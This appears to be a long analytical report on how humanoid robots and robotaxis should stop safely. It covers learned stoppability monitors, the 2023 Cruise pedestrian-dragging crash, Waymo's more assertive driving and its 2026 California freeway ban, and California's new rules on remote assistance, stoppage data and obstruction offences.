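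Ding and colleagues use the term "fail-passive gap" for the mismatch between safety standards, which assume that a machine without power stays safe, and humanoids, which need power to stand still. A shorter stop is also not always safer for a humanoid, because it may have to finish a step before it can stand, and braking too hard can topple it.

A small work cell built around a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, uses certified industrial parts to detect a person and send the stop command. In a conventional Siemens emergency stop with the same structure, two switches then cut the power. Siemens calculates that this last stage fails dangerously about 1.5 times in a billion hours. In the G1 cell, balancing software on an ordinary computer replaces the switches, and nobody has established a failure rate for it.

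Ding and colleagues cut the robot's radio link 12 times, and each time it came to a stable standstill within 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one trial out of ten would still pass 12 in a row about 28% of the time. The robot halts whenever it loses its connection, as the Wuhan robotaxis apparently did. They left the rate of needless stops and the effect on availability to a later study.

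In the worst case, the robot takes about 1.1 seconds to stop after somebody breaks the light curtain. A person at walking pace covers 1.76 metres in that time, which is more than the width of the robot's 3 by 1.5 metre workspace, and the robot may also be walking towards the curtain. A humanoid that stops slowly may therefore need as much empty floor around it as a conventional robot behind a fence, which would remove one of the main reasons for buying a humanoid.

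### Predicting whether a stop will work

If stopping can make a humanoid fall, the robot needs a way to predict whether a stop would succeed. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to do this. They take moments from the robot's normal work, simulate an emergency stop from each one, and record whether the robot ends up standing with both feet on the ground. Most outcomes are easy to predict, so they run further simulations mainly on cases the network gets wrong.

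The network then runs while the robot works. If the estimated chance of a successful stop drops below a chosen level, the robot stops before it reaches a position where it can't stop successfully. A higher level prevents more falls but interrupts more work that would have gone well.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) also deals with states from which the robot can't stop upright. The robot has two separate estimators and attempts a standing stop only if both have recently estimated that it was feasible. Otherwise it makes its joints resist movement, which softens the fall. In simulation, the standing stop worked from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement.

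The estimators wrongly approved a stop in 3.89% of the cases where the robot could not stop safely, and 99.78% of all their approvals were correct. If both figures refer to the same set of starting positions, the roughly 249 wrong approvals were 0.22% of the total, so the estimators approved only about 113,000 stops. The robot could have stopped safely from 173,259 positions, so it would have let itself fall in about a third of the cases where it could have stayed upright. These needless falls are the humanoid equivalent of unneeded stops, and they could hurt someone. The team provides only a basic fall controller and suggests replacing it with a better one.

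Some manufacturers have the robot get closer to the ground instead. Agility Robotics says its warehouse robot Digit 5 avoids people, stops or sits down, depending on the kind of human presence it detects. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees as a person comes around a corner. A robot that is already down has a much shorter distance to fall if the power fails. But it does no work while down, so people passing through a busy aisle could keep it idle for much of the day.

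### A standard in progress

Existing robot standards are written for robots whose base is fixed or stable by itself, so they don't cover balancing robots properly. An ISO committee is drafting one that will, ISO 25785-1, which had reached the committee draft stage. It covers industrial robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. According to the public summary, the standard will deal with all significant hazards, including foreseeable misuse, but the summary doesn't set out the stopping requirements. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. The aim is to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them.

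Prather and Keller's group proposes standard tests of how well a robot keeps its balance when someone pushes it, when it carries a load and when it walks over uneven ground, with minimum scores that depend on where the robot will work. It also wants rules for how a robot should fall, since no controller can prevent every fall. Its example is a robot that plants both feet when a person comes near and takes a pose that would make it fall away from them. The area kept clear around the robot could extend as far as the robot is tall.

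The group also argues that the usual measure, dangerous failures per hour, doesn't suit balance, because a humanoid can fall with every component working if someone bumps into it or the floor is slippery. The group proposes measuring how often the robot succeeds at a task under given conditions, as safety engineers increasingly do for self-driving cars. That would better suit learned monitors like the one from Sun and colleagues, although Ding and colleagues point out that such a monitor does not by itself provide the evidence that certification now requires.

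ISO 25785-1 will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It would not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home, where the robot would meet people like the children who blocked the robot in the Japanese mall. The existing standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, requires designers to minimise instability, but it relies on stability tests developed for wheelchairs.

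## Robotaxis that caused harm by moving when they should have stayed put

Many of the stops described so far protected nobody, but a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is the strongest evidence against just making machines less willing to stop. A Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and stopped, then pulled towards the kerb with her underneath. Cruise (2024), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, contains two reports that the company commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

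### The crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m. the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. Both set off when the light turned green. A woman then began to cross the road on the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal. She got across the robotaxi's lane, but oncoming traffic made her stop in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

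The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends commands to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| 5.8 | It detects a problem with its wheels and begins to stop |
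| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Cruise's cars could travel up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over. This one stopped sooner because the woman's body was holding it back, and one wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the others. The mismatch triggered a separate rule that stops a car when it can't move properly. This default of stopping ended the dragging, although the software still had not recognised that a person was under the car.

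Exponent concluded that the first impact may have been unavoidable, even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have avoided it. The Nissan had hit her two seconds before that, so a car that braked promptly when it detected that collision would have had time to stop.

Philip Koopman, the safety expert quoted earlier, also thinks the car could have stopped in time. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), he adds that it had sped up by 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. What the car did next is less disputed. Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

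### Why the car pulled over

A car that stays in a traffic lane after a crash blocks the road and can cause another crash. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the company's recall filing with the US road safety regulator, describes pulling over as a way to minimise "safety risks and other disruption" after a collision. Whether the car pulled over depended on what it had hit, which part of the car had made contact and how severe the impact seemed.

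The Stanford commentary on the "minimal risk condition" had recommended that a working car pull over in most cases. Koopman suggests that public pressure may also have shaped the design, because Cruise had recently drawn intense criticism for stranded cars that blocked traffic. If he is right, complaints about unneeded stops contributed to a much worse error.

### What the software failed to represent

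The car's software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently and then lost her. The car braked because it detected something in the road ahead, but it did not identify what.

According to Exponent, the car pulled over because its software got her location wrong, not because of this failure to identify her. After a collision, the software treated anything that wasn't a motor vehicle or other large object as a possible person anyway. The car's own body hid most of her from its laser scanners, which could detect only a raised leg off to one side, so the software recorded a side impact and made the car pull over. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

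An error in the car's map then contributed to the decision to move. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop when pulling over, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software searched for another place to stop.

One camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. Koopman argues that a person just detected being hit a few feet from the car must still be nearby, even if the sensors no longer detect her. The software had no way to represent that. He says a car should not move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. The same danger arises when someone is pressed against a car, which supports Waymo's decision not to let its car drive off while an attacker was beside it, even though this kept the riders there.

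### What a short wait would have cost

Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. One of them saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" in a slightly delayed video. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for them, regardless of any pressure to clear the road.

The stopping rule set out earlier supports him. The invented figures for the blackout counted a 30-second wait as a loss of 100 units and a missed stop as a loss of 1,000,000. At that rate, a five-second wait loses about 17 units, so the car should wait if moving has more than about a 1 in 60,000 chance of hurting someone. For a five-minute wait, which loses 1,000 units, the threshold rises to only about 1 in 1,000. The car had just hit something that its software treated as a possible person, so the real chance was surely far higher.

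This works only if someone answers promptly, which Waymo's staff could not always do during the power cut. But collisions are much rarer than dark traffic signals, and a company could have its staff respond first to any car that has just been in a collision.

Koopman also thinks Cruise removed the safety drivers from its cars too early. A driver on board could have prevented the dragging and moved many of the cars that got stranded in traffic, but Cruise would have had to pay a driver for every car.

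### The recall and the end of Cruise's service

Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023 and updated the part that detects collisions. Cruise told the regulator that, with the update, the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. Cruise did not explain in the filing how the new software distinguishes one kind of collision from another, so outsiders can't judge how often it would leave a car standing in traffic after a harmless bump.

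The following August, Cruise issued a recall because its cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist came up behind them, according to *Safety Recall NHTSA · 24E067000* (2024). ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise* reports that federal regulators then closed one investigation of the company but kept open another, into how its cars behaved around pedestrians. Cruise's cars had both braked and moved when they shouldn't have, so making them more cautious or less cautious in every situation would have worsened one of the two faults.

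By then the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It did so on 24 October, citing the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose the pull-over. Cruise's leaders had known about the dragging by the morning after the crash, but its press staff went on telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and did not point out the dragging.

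The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead them. It did not interview the regulators. In a commentary, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise's owner, General Motors, and that its report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions.

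Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios (*Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a report that the pedestrian received more than $8 million. Contrary Research lists Cruise's ride service as suspended.

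In his first paper, Koopman says that a lack of openness, more than the crash, arguably forced Cruise to shut down. The company's collapse is therefore a poor measure of the harm one wrong movement can do. The woman's injuries are better evidence, although no published analysis separates the injuries caused by the dragging from those already caused by the two impacts.

### Waymo's more assertive cars

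Two years after the crash, Waymo was deliberately making its cars less hesitant. The cars used to let everyone else go first at a stop sign, but by the autumn of 2025, people in San Francisco were seeing them change lanes in a tunnel and accelerate hard to avoid waiting their turn (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Wall Street Journal).

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars that are too passive become disruptive. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane, where a car must not cross a double yellow line but also must not obstruct traffic. A human would drive around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too.

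That change removes an unneeded stop, and at least one customer, Jennifer Jeffries, was pleased with the new style. She was once stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. She used to avoid taking Waymos downtown but now doesn't mind, though she finds that they sometimes pass other cars very closely.

Other changes seem to reduce the safety margin somewhat. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, told Bindley that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. He was unhurt, but if he had turned back, the car would have had less time to stop. Koopman says the woman in the Cruise crash might similarly have seen the Nissan coming and run back into the robotaxi's lane. Unlike Waymo's fix after the power cut, setting off sooner gives the car no new information to justify bolder behaviour.

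In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. Ludwick would not discuss individual incidents. In a radio interview carried by WUKY (2025), Bindley said Waymo was clear that it had not set out to make its cars bend the rules. The U-turn may have been a mistake unrelated to the new driving style.

Futurism called the change "bizarre" and argued that it undermined the safety record that had been the industry's main selling point. Its list of bad behaviour includes running red lights, which Bindley's article does not report. EVMagz's *Waymo robotaxis shift to more assertive driving style confirmed by Alphabet unit* is more sympathetic and notes that the old style was seen as disrupting traffic. It also links to news of a planned recall over how Waymo's cars behaved near school buses. A car that passes a stopped school bus has failed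 to stop when it should, but the new style may not be the cause, since in the case mentioned earlier a remote assistant had given the car wrong information.

### California's freeway ban

The DMV restricted Waymo in November 2026, three years after it suspended Cruise. In the main incident, on 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In the other, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which officers hold back the cars behind them.

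California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the ban six days later. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the agency cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries, and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving.

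Waymo also paused freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, by Potter, describes this as the company's second freeway halt of the year. Its cars continued to drive on city streets. By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix.

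Nobody has published evidence that the push for assertive driving caused either freeway incident, though three cars making the same mistake at the same closure suggests a weakness in their shared software. The traffic break also shows why it is hard to write a general rule for going around obstructions. Passing a slow vehicle is usually sensible, and Waymo wanted its cars to pass parked delivery trucks, but passing a patrol car that is holding back traffic is dangerous. Whether a car should pass depends on why the vehicle ahead is slow or stopped.

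Making the cars stop more readily would not necessarily have made the freeways safe either, because a car that stops in a fast lane may get hit from behind. The ban avoids both dangers by keeping the cars off the freeways, but it makes riders' trips slower.

### What the crash record can show

Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, contrasts the ban with Waymo's safety figures. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the difference at 841 crashes. These figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 expected for human drivers.

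An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. It examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical because crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

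These figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers do, and some evidence that assertive driving has not changed that. In December 2025 Waymo was citing 100 million driverless miles, so well over half of the 270 million probably came after its cars had begun to change. A large rise in crashes would have noticeably lowered the overall figure, but a small one might not have. The drop from the 91% Waymo claimed in December 2025 to 82% does not show that its cars got worse, because the earlier figure covered only crashes with serious injuries and the later one covers all injury crashes.

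Waymo's overall crash figure can't tell us how much of the cars' safety advantage comes from stopping when unsure, because the cars also never drink, text or fall asleep. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare crash rates on similar roads before and after a change in the software.

Crash counts also don't measure delay or obstruction. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for half an hour isn't counted unless something hits it. If a driver swerves around the stopped robotaxi and hits a third car, that crash may not count against Waymo. The three cars in the construction closure hit nobody, so they weren't counted either. The Cruise crash would have counted as one injury crash whether the car stayed where it first stopped or dragged the woman 20 feet.

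Waymo's figures work out to one fewer injury crash for roughly every 320,000 miles. To weigh that against the harm its stopped cars do, a city would need to know how long they blocked traffic over the same distance. Waymo's representatives declined to give San Francisco that information after the power cut.

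## Rules for stranded vehicles and for people who obstruct them

When a robotaxi gets stuck in a traffic lane, the law helps decide whether the consequences fall on the company, the people stuck behind the car or whoever made it stop. California rewrote robotaxi companies' duties in 2026. The offences that apply to people who obstruct the cars are mostly general ones that predate driverless cars.

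### Answering the phone within 30 seconds

AB 1777, a California law passed in 2024, gave robotaxi companies new duties towards emergency crews. The state's DMV announced the detailed regulations on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

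California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to staff a phone line for emergency officials whenever its cars are on public roads, and to answer calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the car. An official standing next to the car must be able to reach such a person just as quickly through a voice device.

The rules set a deadline for answering the call but none for clearing the road. Remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, said in March that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car, so firefighters have to do it themselves, KQED reports. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, complained that this turns emergency crews into "default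 roadside assistance". The regulations also require companies to train those crews and publish instructions for removing a car. That should shorten the delay, but firefighters may still have to move cars for the companies.

The 30-second rule has no exception for disasters, although a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on one call to Waymo during a power cut. To comply on such a day, a company has to pay for spare capacity, either staff who are idle most of the time or a team that answers only emergency crews.

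### Clearing an emergency zone

Emergency officials can now also send a company an "emergency geofencing message", which identifies a place that its cars must leave or avoid. The regulation requires the company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of receiving the message. This is less strict than the DMV's announcement, which says that any car already inside the zone must exit. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department changed its definition of the zone after commenters objected that the draft went further than AB 1777.

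Messages directing cars to leave are most useful early, while the cars can still move. The two-minute limit leaves little time for an employee to read a message and relay it by hand, so it gives companies a reason to adopt the direct software link that Waymo would not commit to in March.

### Where the car may come to rest

The California regulations define a minimal risk condition much as J3016 does, but they also address where the car stops. A permit applicant must describe how its car comes to a controlled stop after a dangerous failure of the driving system, including how it moves clear of the traffic lanes "to the extent practicable".

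This applies to failures, but the cars that waited at dark traffic signals in December 2025 had not failed in that sense, because they were following a rule to ask before proceeding. The company must also describe its backup for a lost communication link and what its staff do once a car has reached a minimal risk condition. Both are relevant to a stoppage like the one in Wuhan, but the regulations largely let the company decide what the backup and staff procedures should be.

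United Nations rules have also accepted a stop in the lane. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over. If that person does not respond, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. The original text required it to stop in its lane, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². Amendments in 2022 added automated lane changes, which make it possible to stop elsewhere. The regulation does not cover robotaxis, and its approach suits them poorly because it depends on someone in the car being able to drive it away afterwards.

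The draft Chinese standard of June 2026 goes a little further and gives pulling over as an example of a safe stop. None of these rules can guarantee a clear lane, because stopping in place may be the best option for a damaged car.

### Who may advise the cars

California originally proposed requiring a state permit for both remote drivers and remote assistants. The final version requires one only for remote drivers, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Assistants need a driving licence. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which contains the staffing rules for both testing and commercial service, does not specify which country must have issued it, so companies can apparently keep using assistants abroad.

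The article requires training and certification for each type of request an assistant handles. It also requires the company to explain how it decides how many assistants must be available at any time, but it sets no minimum number per car. Waymo's problem in the December power cut was the length of the queue, not the assistants' qualifications. The explanation will help only if the DMV asks what happens when all the cars in a neighbourhood request help at once.

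### Notices instead of fines

Under an earlier draft of AB 1777, the manufacturer would have received the citation for a driverless car's traffic violations, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The final law instead created a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance," which a police officer can issue after seeing an apparent violation. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent because the car seemed dangerous.

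The notice carries no fine, although news reports and the DMV's own announcement speak of citing the companies. Under *Vehicle Code section 38752*, as published by Public.Law, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may contest it. According to the trucking magazine Land Line, critics pointed out that AB 1777 does not specify what happens after a notice, or if a company fails to report one. The regulations partly fill this gap by allowing the DMV to demand sensor data and video after a notice, and to restrict or suspend the permit of a company that breaks the reporting rules.

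A stranded car could itself be grounds for a notice. California's Vehicle Code forbids stopping a vehicle so that it blocks the normal movement of traffic, unless the stop is necessary for safe operation or the law requires it. A company could invoke the safety exception for almost any stop its cars make when unsure. That argument is good for the first few seconds, while the car is identifying what it has detected, but much weaker after half an hour, when the car is still stopped because the company has too few remote assistance staff.

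### Restricting one company or pausing them all

The DMV once had few options between tolerating a problem and suspending a permit, but the new regulations let it reduce a company's fleet, operating area or hours, or require a person on board. It can impose restrictions immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", defined as a substantial likelihood of severe injury. The November ban on Waymo's freeway driving was one such restriction.

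Traffic delay alone would not meet that definition. Blocked ambulances might, but the DMV would have to show that severe injury was likely. In other cases it normally has to give the company 30 days' notice, so its power to act immediately is better suited to dangerous driving than to stopped cars.

China's nationwide pause on new permits after the Wuhan stoppage was much broader, and it restricted Baidu's competitors because of Baidu's fault. Such a pause makes sense if regulators suspect that other fleets have the same weakness. They might well suspect this if several companies' cars stop when they lose their connection. A pause also gives every company a reason to care about mass stoppages, even if it has never had one.

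By early September, though, no one had publicly explained the fault that had held up permits for Baidu's competitors, so they could learn little from it. In California, Waymo explained the December queue in some detail but withheld how long its cars had stood in the road.

### Whether the public should see the stoppage data

Access to that information was disputed before the California Public Utilities Commission. In its February 2026 filing, SFMTA asked the commission to reject claims that stoppages on public roads are confidential. It wanted the number, duration and location of the stops to be public because emergency planners need to know whether cars tend to get stuck near fire stations, hospitals or transit lines. Waymo voluntarily gave the total for the power cut, but planners could not tell from that whether cars tend to stop near those places.

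The agency also proposed setting out in advance which data are public, to avoid a repeat of its experience with ride-hailing companies, which it says have litigated similar claims for more than a decade. Separately, it asked that companies write emergency plans scaled to the size of their fleets, consult the city on them and test them in joint exercises.

Waymo argues mainly that the information is a trade secret, a claim it at first made even for the number of stalled cars. California law protects information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A detailed log might qualify, since a competitor could learn from it where Waymo's cars are concentrated and which situations its software handles badly. Waymo also argues that the events need expert review, but that is a reason to publish an explanation with the figures rather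 than to withhold them.

The secrecy claim is weaker for totals, because anyone on the street can see a stopped car and Waymo has since released the December total itself. Publishing exact locations carries another risk, since a public map of where the cars get stuck could help people who want to stop them. The commission could publish totals and durations for each district and give the precise records only to emergency planners. That would meet most of the city's need, though outside researchers would have less to check.

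The DMV now collects its own data, but more narrowly. It counts an "immobilization" only if the car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and must be retrieved or driven by a human. Of Waymo's 1,593 stoppage events during the power cut, at most about 64 would have counted, because in the rest the car drove on by itself. A car that blocked an intersection for 40 minutes while waiting for advice and then drove off would not be counted.

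For each reportable stop, a company must give the time, place and duration, and record whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on rail tracks or was one of several stranded close together. Companies in commercial service report every quarter. They may submit a redacted version for public release but must justify each redaction, so the argument over secrecy could start again at the DMV.

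Congress has considered a wider rule. H.R. 4376, a bill by Representative Kevin Mullin, would make companies publish their driverless mileage along with unplanned stops and blocked emergency vehicles (SFCTA, 2026). Cities could then compare how often each company's cars stop per mile, which they can't do with only the total number of stops. SFCTA staff advised on the bill, and a House subcommittee held a hearing on it on 13 January 2026.

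Duration matters even more if a city charges companies by the minute for blocking a lane, which would make them account for delays that other people now bear. Charging from the first second would be dangerous, because it would reward companies for letting a car move before anyone had checked that it was safe. Starting the charge after a few minutes would instead encourage companies to respond to their cars and send crews promptly.

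### Offences that fit some obstructions

All these duties fall on companies. The DMV's deployment rules don't make it an offence to block a car, so California prosecutors have to find a general offence that fits.

| General offence in California | What it covers | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Vandalism | Damaging or defacing property | The men who smashed the windows of Sherman Watson's car |
| Tampering with a vehicle | Wilfully interfering with it without the owner's consent | Someone who handles a car's sensors |
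| Obstructing free movement | Wilfully and maliciously blocking a person in a public place | The men who stood in front of Amina Green's car |
| False imprisonment | Unlawfully restricting someone's liberty | Attackers who keep riders from leaving |

False imprisonment is probably the best description of what happened to Doug Fulop and his companions. They could have unlocked the doors, but a man outside was threatening to kill them, and a threat can be enough to confine people.

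The offences in the table are harder to apply to an empty car. Blocking it imprisons nobody, and merely standing in front of it does no damage. The offence of obstructing free movement protects people rather than vehicles, so a prosecutor might have to base the charge on the drivers stuck behind the car. Denver's prosecutors ran into a similar gap. The disorderly conduct charge against Carolyn Marvin in Philadelphia avoids that gap, but it is a loose fit.

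### Britain's general laws and its 2022 review

Under the Highways Act 1980, it is an offence in English law to wilfully obstruct free passage along a highway without lawful authority or excuse. The offence doesn't require damage or a passenger, so someone who repeatedly blocked empty robotaxis could face a charge. The Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it a more serious offence to interfere with vehicles, roads or traffic equipment in an obviously dangerous way.

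The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, reviewed the rules for automated vehicles in a joint report of January 2022. They recommended adding a more serious version of that second offence, for interference that leads to death or serious injury where an automated vehicle is involved in the chain of events. This targets people who make a car dangerous, so it would not cover someone who only delays one.

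The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which followed the review, is mostly about companies. It sets up a system for authorising self-driving vehicles, makes a company answerable for how each authorised vehicle drives, and provides for licensed operators to oversee journeys in which nobody on board is in charge. Under such a system, a regulator can ask a company why its cars stop so often without having to find a driver to blame.

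The Highways Act's exception for a lawful excuse lets courts find some protests lawful. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court considered the case of protesters who had blocked a road to an arms fair. It held that even deliberate obstruction can be lawful if a conviction would disproportionately restrict the protesters' rights. Courts consider factors such as how long the obstruction lasted and how much it inconvenienced others. The San Francisco activists, who left occupied cars and bus routes alone, would have had a better argument than the men who trapped riders. But courts decide each case only afterwards, so protesters and police can't be sure in advance whether an obstruction is lawful.

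### How much a new offence would deter

If interfering with an automated vehicle were a specific offence, prosecutors would not need to look for damage. The cars' cameras can supply evidence because they record whoever is in front of them. Criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, so cameras should deter people more than long sentences.

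The cases so far suggest that recordings alone do not raise that chance much. Police in Denver had video of the man but could not name him, and in Watson's case they could not seek Waymo's video unless the company wanted to press charges. An offence that protected riders and other road users, as well as the owner's property, would let police pursue a case the company preferred to drop.

A modest fine would deter few people at the present rate of enforcement. If one obstruction in 30 led to a $500 fine, the average penalty would be about $17 per obstruction. That might discourage teenagers who do it for fun, but probably not someone with a grudge. Prosecution may even give protesters the publicity they want.

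The wording would also have to exclude many innocent people. Pedestrians delay robotaxis whenever they misjudge a gap or stop in the road to pick something up. Jaywalking rules, which Millard-Ball saw as one way to keep traffic moving, now apply to few of these pedestrians in California. Since 2023, police there may stop a pedestrian for jaywalking only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision. A car that brakes reliably reduces that danger, which makes it harder to penalise people for stepping out in front of it.

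A narrower offence could require that someone intended to stop the vehicle from moving and kept blocking it after a clear request to let it pass. The penalty could be heavier if riders were inside or an ambulance was waiting behind. The offence would not apply to careless pedestrians or to a protester who moved when asked. But it would also miss someone who stops a car and leaves before anyone can ask them to move, as the man in Denver did.
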